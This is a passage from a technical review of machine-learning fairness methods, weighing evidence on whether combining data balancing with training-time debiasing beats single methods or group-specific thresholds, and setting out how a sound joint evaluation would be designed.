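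A tweet's words might favour "sad" by 3 to 1. If the tweet is in African American English, the skew in the data favours "happy" by 4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 3 for "happy", so the model gets a fairly clear case wrong. The same words in Standard American English would give odds of 12 to 1 for "sad". The gate supplies the dialect directly, and ordinary training rewards the model for using it. The skew has less effect on a model without the gate, which has to infer the dialect from the wording.

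In the balanced data, each dialect has as many happy tweets as sad ones, so dialect alone no longer predicts the label. The odds that the example is "sad" are 3 to 1 in both dialects. The extra encoders can then reduce the loss only by modeling the words of each dialect better, which is what Han and colleagues designed them to do. On balanced data, the gate narrowed the gap by 7.7 points.

Accuracy followed the same pattern, at 71.6% with ordinary training, 74.0% with balancing, 64.8% with the gate and 74.9% with both. (Han and colleagues write that the gate alone raised accuracy on both of their datasets, but in their own figures it fell on the tweets.) An ungated network with slightly more parameters than the gated one had a gap of 20.9 on balanced data, about the same as the small network, so the gain didn't come from the gated model's extra parameters.

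On the biographies, where the model has to guess a person's profession, the effect was much smaller:

| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| With the gate | 19.2 | 9.2 |

Adding the separate effects gives an expected gap of 12.9 points, so the interaction is −3.7. With the data already balanced, adding the gate narrowed the gap by only 0.5 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Nearly all of the interaction arises because balancing removes the harm that the gate does on its own. An interaction can therefore look favourable even when the combination is hardly better than one of the methods alone.

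This gated model also needs A at prediction time, so it would expose an employer to much the same legal risk as group-specific thresholds. Giving the group encoders equal weight removes the need for A, but without balancing, this approach left a gap of 30.2 on the tweets, almost the same as with ordinary training.

Two simpler changes did better than the combination on the tweets. One was to adjust the gate after training, without balancing the data. The best settings sent most of each group's signal through the *other* group's encoder, and the gap fell to 7.1 with an accuracy of 73.5%. This method also needs A at prediction time.

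The other was to weight the data past balance, so that only 40% of the tweets in African American English counted as happy, a mild version of the opposite stereotype. Without the gate, this reduced the gap to 11.3, with an accuracy of 74.5%. Han and colleagues' experiment was preliminary, and they seem to have picked the 40% by looking at the test results. Still, the stronger weighting achieved more than balancing and the gate together, and it doesn't need A at prediction.

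### Balancing with methods that remove group information

Han and colleagues also combined balancing with two methods that try to remove the protected attribute from the network's representation. One trains several adversaries at once, and the other is iterative nullspace projection. The balancing method in the table is reweighting for the tweets and subsampling for the biographies, as in the results above.

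| | Gap, original data | Gap, balanced data | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, ordinary training | 31.0 | 21.5 | |
| Tweets, adversaries | 18.5 | 18.9 | +9.9 |
| Tweets, projection | 33.8 | 15.7 | −8.6 |
| Biographies, ordinary training | 16.0 | 9.7 | |
| Biographies, adversaries | 12.6 | 9.9 | +3.6 |
| Biographies, projection | 6.7 | 5.9 | +5.5 |

They conclude that balancing the data and removing group information are complementary, but this table hardly supports that for the adversaries. On both datasets, the combination did no better than the better of the two methods alone, and on the tweets it took 108 times as long to train as an ordinary model. The two methods probably overlap. Once dialect no longer predicts the label, representing dialect helps the network less, so there is less for the adversaries to remove.

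One version did help. With subsampling instead of reweighting, the gap on the tweets was 23.2 with balancing, 18.5 with the adversaries and 14.3 with both. By subtraction, that is an interaction of +3.6. But one could equally say that subsampling leaves 75% of the original gap and the adversaries leave 60%. If each method removed the same share of whatever gap it found, the combination would leave about 45%, or 14 points, which is almost exactly what happened. Whether two methods interact can depend on whether one counts in points or in proportions. (The gate's −41.9 is far too large for this to matter.)

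Projection gained more from balancing, at least on the tweets, though its results there varied by about 3 points between runs. On the biographies, projection had the smallest gaps, but it lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 70.5% on its own and to 73.2% with balancing. Subsampling alone kept accuracy at 79.4%.

All these comparisons also depend on how well the researchers tuned each method. For their later software toolkit, *fairlib*, Han and other colleagues reran several of the methods on the same datasets and searched more carefully for good settings. On the tweets, their fairness scores correspond to a gap of about 12 points with balancing alone and 11 with a single adversary, both smaller than the 13.8 that the gate and balancing had achieved together. The results aren't fully comparable, because ordinary training had a larger gap in the rerun, 39 points instead of 31. But they make it doubtful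 that Han and colleagues' combinations achieved anything that one well-tuned method couldn't.

### Generated images with an adversary

Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA*, combined generated images with adversarial training. Their main task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal photographs. They made the training set as imbalanced as possible by removing every diseased patient classified as dark-skinned. Because they lacked reliable records of race, they estimated skin colour from the colour of the retina.

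The data change adds synthetic images of the combination of skin colour and disease that is missing from the training data. An image generator learns from the remaining photographs, and a second network then adjusts the generator's output step by step until the image shows that combination. The training change adds an adversary that tries to predict skin colour from the true label and the classifier's internal representation. This method targets equalized odds.

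Paul and colleagues ran similar tests on celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell older people from younger ones. In one test they left out all older women, and in the other they left out all older people with darker skin. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two groups in percentage points. The retinal column compares Black and white patients, as a clinician had classified them.

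| | Retinas | Faces, by sex | Faces, by skin colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| Generated images | 7.5 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| Adversary | 5.0 | 14.0 | 9.6 |
| Both | 4.0 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
| Both, with generated images hidden from the adversary | 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.3 |

In the retinal test, the gap nearly disappeared and accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.8%. But the test used only 400 images, and the margin of error on each gap is 8 to 9 points, so the data can't show that any of the debiasing methods was better than another. The gap predicted from the separate effects is 2.0 points, and both versions of the combination are well within the margin of error of that figure. A larger test, with 2,400 images grouped by estimated skin colour, is also inconclusive, because ordinary training had a gap of only 3.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.7.

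The combination did worse on faces, where the margins are about 2 points. Simply using both methods together left a larger gap than using either alone, with interactions of +13.0 for sex and +7.3 for skin colour. In the test by skin colour, the combination was also less accurate than ordinary training, at 69.6% compared with 74.4%.

Paul and colleagues suspected beforehand that the adversary might magnify any differences between generated and real images. All the older women in the training set came from the generator, so among older faces, any flaw in the generated images reveals a person's sex. The adversary can detect those flaws, and the classifier then discards features that distinguish generated faces from real ones instead of features that distinguish women from men.

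Hiding the generated images from the adversary solved most of this problem. The gaps fell to 11.8 and 7.3 points, but this was only 1 to 2 points lower than with either method alone. The interactions were still positive (+6.4 and +2.4). In the test by skin colour, the adversary alone was also more accurate than the improved combination (76.5% compared with 75.1%). Group-specific thresholds left gaps of 1 point or less on the faces, but choosing them required real validation photographs of the people missing from the training set.

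### Sixty pipelines on four tabular datasets

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) is the broadest study. It took two methods that change the data, four that change the training and three that adjust the outputs, and tried every combination with at most one method from each stage. This gives 50 combinations, plus the nine single methods and ordinary training. All 60 used logistic regression and default settings, on three random splits of each of the Adult, Compas, German credit and bank marketing datasets. The study used nine fairness measures, and measured predictive performance by accuracy and F1 score.

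On average, using more methods improved fairness but worsened predictions. Across the group fairness measures, the share of results with a gap below 1 point rose from 2% with ordinary training to 12% with three methods. But a single method still did better than two in 44% of the fairness comparisons. Adding a third method brought no further improvement on that count and worsened predictive performance three quarters of the time.

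The unprivileged group lost more performance than the privileged group. When three methods were applied instead of none, the average F1 score fell from 69% to 61% in the privileged group and from 63% to 49% in the unprivileged group, so the gap between them doubled from about 6 points to about 12. The unprivileged group's rate of positive predictions rose from 34% to 44%. Ghai and colleagues attribute part of the lost performance to the methods' tendency to give more positive predictions to the unprivileged group and more negative ones to the privileged group. As in the adversarial experiment on Adult, many of the additional positive predictions must have been wrong according to the recorded labels. If those labels are biased against the unprivileged group, some of the measured loss comes from errors in the labels rather than in the predictions.

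Levelling down was also common. On the Adult dataset, 13 of the methods and combinations that Ghai and colleagues examined narrowed the gap in false negative rates, and 10 of those 13 raised the false negative rate of at least one group.

None of these averages isolates the pairing of a data change with a training change. Only 8 of the 50 combinations are exactly that pair. Another 12 combine a training change with an adjustment of the outputs (post-processing), 6 combine a data change with post-processing, and 24 use all three. The result for "two methods" therefore comes mostly from combinations that include post-processing.

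How a pair of methods ranks depends heavily on the methods chosen and the measure used. Ghai and colleagues ranked all 60 configurations on each measure. Calmon and colleagues' optimized preprocessing followed by Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach came third for demographic parity, though neither method made the top ten alone. The same pair came last on the difference between groups in false omission rate, the share of rejected people who should have been accepted. Optimized preprocessing combined with the prejudice remover did best on that measure but had the worst accuracy of any configuration.

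Swapping one component could have a large effect. The configuration that appeared most often in the top tens changed the data, the training and the outputs. Replacing only its last step with a different kind of post-processing produced the configuration that appeared most often in the bottom tens, though that one still ranked first for demographic parity. Optimized preprocessing had runtime problems on the bank marketing data, so its averages may cover fewer datasets than the others, which weakens the rankings.

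With ordinary training, configurations with high F1 scores tended to have large gaps in positive predictions (a rank correlation of 0.68). This correlation disappeared when three debiasing methods were combined. Ghai and colleagues take this as evidence that combinations reduce bias without losing too much performance. But the 0.68 correlation comes from one method on four datasets with three splits each, so it mostly reflects differences between the datasets.

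### Fairway and a credit-scoring study

*Fairway* (Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) combines a change to the data with a search for better training settings. It first trains one model on each group and deletes every training record on which the two models disagree, on the theory that such records are likely to have biased labels. This removed 12.6% of the records in Adult when sex was the protected attribute. It then tunes the settings of a logistic regression on validation data for high recall (the true positive rate), few false positives and small gaps between the groups.

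On five datasets, Chakraborty and colleagues compared ordinary training with deleting records, tuning, and doing both. Deleting records narrowed the gaps more than tuning did, but the tuned models predicted as well or better. Doing both worked best in most cases, including on all four measures for a dataset of credit card defaults.

The combination looks less impressive when compared with other methods. On Adult, it reduced the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.30 to 0.03, but recall fell from 42% to 24%. Kamiran and Calders's reweighting reached the same gap with a recall of 41%, and training with an adversary reached 0.02 with that same recall, though the combination produced fewer false positives than either. On Compas, with race as the protected attribute, the combination widened the gap from 0.09 to 0.13.

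*The more the merrier* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) tested pairs of methods on simulated loan applicants and on the German credit data, keeping each method's settings fixed when combining it with another. In the simulation, reweighting and the prejudice remover were each about 60% accurate alone and 74% accurate together. The method applied last tended to dominate the result, and pairs that combined a data change with a training change were more stable than pairs that included post-processing.

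Their best example combined the disparate impact remover with a fairness constraint. It was 83% accurate with no measured gap, while the two methods alone were 66% and 77% accurate. But 17% of the simulated applicants default, so a rule that approves everyone would also be 83% accurate and have no gap, and the combined method may be doing little more than approving everyone.

The fairness measure is a problem as well. As printed, it is

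$$\tfrac12\,\bigl|(\mathrm{FPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_0)+(\mathrm{FNR}_1-\mathrm{FNR}_0)\bigr|$$

where FPR and FNR are each group's false positive and false negative rates. If a model is simply harsher on group 1, its false positive rate might be 20 points lower and its false negative rate 20 points higher. The two differences cancel, and the measure is zero. Equalized odds would count both differences as violations.

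### Which results recur

The COCO and imSitu experiments provide two more sets of four results. In both experiments, balancing alone slightly increased bias amplification. The interaction between balancing and the adversary is −2.6 points on COCO and −3.1 points on imSitu.

Across the experiments with all four results, the interaction is negative wherever one of the methods made things worse by itself, as the gate did on both text datasets, projection did on the tweets, and balancing did on COCO and imSitu. Where both methods helped, as with the adversaries on text and the generated faces, the interaction is positive. Only the retinal images don't clearly fit this pattern, and those results are too noisy to count against it.

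Some of this is arithmetic, because when two methods both work well, there is soon no gap left to remove. Random error also plays a part, since an unluckily bad result for a single method makes the interaction more negative and the combination look better than it is. The gate on the tweets is the only case where the interaction is large and has a clear mechanism, and the combination also does much better than either method alone.

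In 10 of 12 comparisons, the combination had a smaller gap than the better of its two parts alone, but in seven of those 10 the improvement was about 2 points or less. Six of the comparisons are on text, two on COCO and imSitu, and four on retinas and faces, counting the version of TARA that hides generated images from the adversary. Combining methods can also make results worse when one is added without being adapted to the other, as in the face experiments, or when a regularizer is added to balanced data and the input causes the label.

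Combining methods can also bring gains when both are of the same kind. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, combined two data changes, reweighting and gender-swapped copies, for a model that detects toxic comments. They measured the gap in toxic predictions between comments about women and those about men, and how much the predictions changed when they swapped the gendered words within a comment.

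| | Gap between comments | Change after swapping words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Reweighting | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Swapped copies | 3.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Both | 1.8 points | 0.3 points |

Each method alone improved one measure and worsened the other, while the combination improved both. The combination helped because the methods addressed different problems, not because they acted at different stages. Combining methods from different stages doesn't guarantee such a gain. On problems with many classes, Zhang and colleagues trained models with a fairness constraint until the gap fell below a threshold and then adjusted the outputs, but the results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

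The weakest point in this literature is its comparison of combined methods with ordinary training and with single methods. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training was competitive with specialized fairness methods across seven datasets. RandAug, a standard technique that randomly distorts training images regardless of group, improved both fairness and accuracy on several of those datasets. A combined method has more settings to adjust than either of its parts, so researchers have more chances to get a good result through luck or tuning.

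*FairSelect* (2026), a software framework, runs ordinary training, then each chosen method alone, then all of them together. With one data change and one training change selected, this gives the four results needed to measure an interaction. An employer could do the same runs on its own records, but with only 80 hired members of group 1, it could not distinguish an interaction of a few points from chance.

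## The argument for studying the two together, and the objections

On the tweets, Han and colleagues' gate widened the gap when they used it alone and narrowed it when they also balanced the data. One striking case doesn't justify a general rule, but a broader argument for joint evaluation has four premises:

1. Distributional and algorithmic methods address partly different causes of unfairness. Generated images can supply examples that the data lack, for instance, while separate heads can fit groups that need different rules.
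2. The effect of one kind depends on the other, as with the gate, or the penalty that did more harm on balanced reviews.
3. Separate tests don't predict that dependence. In the face experiments, two methods that each narrowed the gap left a larger one when simply used together.
4. People who build models usually control more than one stage. The employer, for example, has both the records and the training code.

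Therefore, researchers should evaluate the two kinds jointly.

The difference in causes is a reason to use both kinds of debiasing, but not to test them together. If their effects added up, one could measure each separately and add the results. The argument for joint testing therefore rests mainly on the claims about dependence and prediction, for which the evidence is mixed. The sign of the interaction was fairly predictable but its size was not, and the combination was rarely much better than the best single method. This supports testing a combination before using it, but is weaker support for testing every possible pair.

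The evidence about what practitioners can change is indirect. Hort and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners named collecting more training data as their most common remedy, so evidently many of them can change their data. But Defrance and colleagues point out that outsiders can't apply distributional methods to a classifier trained on private records. An employer that buys a finished screening system may control neither the data nor the training.

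### How researchers usually compare methods

Hort and colleagues counted which other methods researchers used for comparison when they proposed a new one. A publication can appear in several columns.

| Kind of method proposed | Publications | Compared with distributional | Compared with algorithmic | Compared with post-processing | No other fairness method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | 114 | 55 | 37 | 16 | 50 |
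| Algorithmic | 184 | 56 | 108 | 51 | 66 |
| Post-processing | 52 | 17 | 25 | 27 | 16 |

In a survey of 341 publications, fewer than a third of those on distributional methods included an algorithmic method for comparison, and a similarly small share of those on algorithmic methods included a distributional one. Seventy publications used several techniques at once, but only 28 of the 341 combined a data change with a training change. The survey covers tabular data and its searches ended in July 2022, so it misses most of the work on images and text and anything published since.

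Other habits make the published comparisons hard to generalize. Publications used an average of 2.7 datasets, and 77% of those with experiments used the Adult dataset. About 70% tried only one type of model, and 45% reported only one fairness measure. Only four compared their method with a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. That check takes little effort, and it would have raised doubts about the simulated loan model that was 83% accurate when 83% of applicants repaid.

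### Cost, credit and simple balancing

Joint tests multiply the number of experiments. Testing d data changes and t training changes separately takes 1 + d + t models, while testing every pair as well takes (1 + d)(1 + t). With three stages, Ghai and colleagues needed 60 configurations instead of 10. Tuning increases the number further. If each of two methods has ten possible settings, a full search takes 121 models instead of 21.

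An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference. If each gap has an independent random error of size s, the difference between two gaps has an error of 1.4s and the interaction has an error of 2s. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the difference therefore takes twice as many repetitions. However, the four models together give a better estimate of each method's average effect, with an error of s.

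None of this is a serious obstacle for logistic regression on a table of applicants, and a researcher can limit the tests to pairs that someone would plausibly use. Researchers could rarely afford four complete pretraining runs of a large language model, so the objection mostly holds in that case. They can still run the four tests at the fine-tuning stage or on a smaller model, but the interaction may change with scale.

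Another objection is that combining two methods hides which one worked. This is a good objection to reporting only the combined result, but measuring the results with neither method, each alone, and both mostly answers it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used this design to separate the effects of privacy and fairness methods. They trained on real records and on private artificial records, each with and without a fairness method. The same design works for a data change and a training change.

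Even with four results, there may be no unique way to divide the credit between balancing and the gate. On the tweets, the two together reduced the gap by 17.2 points. If balancing is counted first, it accounts for 9.5 points of the reduction and the gate for 7.7. If the gate is counted first, it adds 34.2 points to the gap and balancing removes 51.4. An employer that has already balanced its data doesn't need to settle this, because it only needs to know that adding the gate removes another 7.7 points.

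Simple balancing may also be enough. It matched specialized methods on several benchmarks, and in theory it is optimal under some causal conditions. But few people know the causal structure of their data, and balancing left most of the bias amplification on COCO. A joint study includes a model trained on balanced data alone, so it can show that the added algorithm is unnecessary. The objection does set a useful standard, because a combination that beats ordinary training but not balancing alone isn't worth the extra effort.

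### One accurate model with group-specific thresholds

The most serious challenge comes from post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that the best approach is to train the most accurate model available and then choose a threshold for each group. They trained about 11,000 models in 11 scenarios on six datasets of between 49,000 and 2.3 million records each.

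The main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census data, such as income and employment, with four racial groups. Cruz and Hardt compared 20 algorithms. Four were ordinary, including gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The other 16 paired an ordinary algorithm with a fairness method. Two of the fairness methods were distributional, and the algorithmic ones included both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' approach. Cruz and Hardt trained each algorithm with 50 randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per task.

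Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in earlier comparisons. One is that researchers usually made post-processing equalize error rates exactly, while letting other methods leave a gap. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 10%, a model can find 80% of the qualified people in group 0 but only 60% in group 1. Exact equality holds group 0 to 60% as well, while a permitted gap of 5 points lets it reach 65%. Cruz and Hardt therefore choose thresholds that maximize accuracy subject to

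$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b,Y=y)\bigr|\le r$$

for every pair of groups a and b, where r is the permitted gap.

The other flaw is that different methods start from models of different quality. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained with a fairness method and choose new thresholds for accuracy alone, which they call *unprocessing*. Suppose an ordinary model is 85% accurate with a gap of 30 points, and a fairness-trained one is 82% accurate with a gap of 5. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 84%, its underlying scores are probably worse than the first model's, and choosing new thresholds for the first model should give at least 82% accuracy with a gap of 5 points.

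For each task, Cruz and Hardt selected the model that was most accurate on validation data before post-processing and adjusted its thresholds for a range of permitted gaps. On new data, the resulting curve matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the margin of error, on every task. Without post-processing, the distributional methods had poor trade-offs. The randomized version of Agarwal and colleagues' approach was among the best, but it took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting.

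Theory helps explain the result. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, setting thresholds on those scores comes close to the best possible solution. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It splits ordinary algorithmic methods into two steps. The first trains for performance alone, and the second needs only the resulting predictions and the fairness constraint. Applying the second step after training gave almost exactly the same results as the original methods.

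Thresholds can even help with biased labels. Suppose again that the employer wrongly rejected 160 of the 240 fit members of group 1, and that the features show who is fit. A fit member of group 1 then has a one in three chance of being recorded as hired, and an unfit one has no chance. With a pass mark of 30% for group 1, the model recommends exactly the 240 fit people.

But Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, where boosting probably comes close to the true probabilities, and they say that images and text remain to be explored. They considered only equality of error rates. Their method also needs each new person's group, which rules it out for many employers. None of their 20 algorithms combined a distributional method with an algorithmic one.

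In Cruz and Hardt's own results, the most accurate model on three of the five tasks came from a fairness method. For employment and commuting time, it used boosting on features from which a distributional method had removed correlations with race. For predicting who would move house, it used boosting with Agarwal and colleagues' grid search. Cruz and Hardt interpret this as evidence that these methods found more accurate scores, though the winning margin among 1,000 models could also be luck. Either way, the best procedure on those tasks changed the data or the training before it adjusted the thresholds, so the study doesn't show that the earlier stages are irrelevant.

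Thresholds also can't separate people with the same score. If a model gives fit and unfit members of group 1 identical scores, the employer needs better features, data or training. A joint study could therefore test whether using the two kinds of method together improves the scores. If it doesn't, and the law allows group-specific thresholds, there is little reason to combine the methods on tabular data.

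### When thresholds help and when they harm

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used a standard tool from the Fairlearn toolkit to test thresholds in eight settings, from criminal justice to farm lending, for a total of 21 combinations of model and setting. Thresholds for demographic parity narrowed the gap in positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5.

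Most of the failures at large gaps were measurement problems, as these examples show:

| Model and data | Change in gap, original test | Change in gap, corrected test | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Compas | 54.5 to 71.4 points | 38.5 to 18.7 points | Leave out groups with under 30 people |
| Boosting, census income | 30.2 to 37.3 points | 30.2 to 7.8 points | Leave out groups with under 30 people |
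| Random forest, student grades | 23.5 to 36.3 points | 23.5 to 0.7 points | Choose thresholds on held-out records |

Narla measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups. The Compas test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one person's prediction could determine the whole gap. Without such tiny groups, thresholds helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was a random forest that fitted its training records perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records didn't work well on new ones.

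The evidence of harm at small gaps is thin, consisting of three increases of 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points on two lending datasets. A result that looks like a success is more worrying. On consumer loans, a boosting model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Thresholds brought this ratio to 0.97 by raising the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

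It's hard to know how much of that increase the fairness constraint caused, because the way of setting the cutoff also changed. The thresholds maximized balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight, while the original model used the standard cutoff. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require another model that maximizes balanced accuracy without a constraint.

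### A sound joint study

A joint study starts with a two-by-two design: ordinary training, each method alone, and both together. Given Cruz and Hardt's results, it should also include the ordinary model with group-specific thresholds, even if the employer couldn't legally use them. Unprocessing all four models would show whether either change improved the underlying scores or only moved the decisions along the same trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness.

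Combining the two approaches adds settings to tune, so unless every model gets the same amount of tuning, the combination has more chances to score well by luck. If only noise separated the settings, the best of 100 validation scores would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10 about 1.5. Trying the same number of random settings for every model, as Cruz and Hardt did, removes this advantage, and scoring the selected models on a separate test set avoids the inflation.

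The datasets should also be the same size. Subsampling the applicant table to four equal cells leaves 320 records, so a model trained on them should be compared with one trained on 320 records drawn at random from the full table. The random set would contain about 26 hired members of group 1, compared with 80 in the balanced set. A difference between the models would then reflect the balance of the data rather than the loss of 680 records.

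Results should cover the whole trade-off curve, because the ranking of methods can depend on which point is compared. Shen and colleagues compared iterative nullspace projection with a contrastive training loss on the biographies dataset. Projection reached a higher fairness score among models with at least 70% accuracy (about 0.95 versus 0.89), but the contrastive loss was more accurate among models with a fairness score of at least 0.96 (about 53% versus 49%). Interactions can also depend on the point chosen, so it is best to compare all four gaps at the same accuracy and repeat the comparison at several accuracy levels.

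The study should report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) describes one earlier evaluation in which debiasing worsened performance for every group, and another in which it harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. The total number of positive predictions also matters, because an employer with a fixed number of jobs can't hire extra people. In Ghai and colleagues' experiments, using three methods raised the overall rate of positive predictions by 7 points.

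Finally, the researchers need to know how biased the test labels are. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data seemed to produce parity by the usual measures, while data from a hiring audit still showed a disparity of about 10%. Defrance and colleagues use a dataset of 856 students labelled with both people's guesses about how the students would do and the students' actual results. Researchers can train a model on the guesses and test it on the results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports an experiment with student data of this kind, in which the guesses were biased against male students. Competing debiasing methods looked better than the proposed one when tested on the biased labels, but worse when tested on the actual results.

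Such datasets are rare and usually small. Suppose a test set contains only 80 qualified members of group 1, and each model correctly identifies about half of them. If the models' errors were independent, the standard error of the interaction in that group's true positive rate would be 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 10,000 qualified members of group 1, or somewhat fewer if the models make mistakes about the same people. Simulation can produce that many records with a known amount of label bias. Angelozzi and Arcolezi generated 30,000 records this way, but simulated bias may be simpler than the bias in an employer's decisions.
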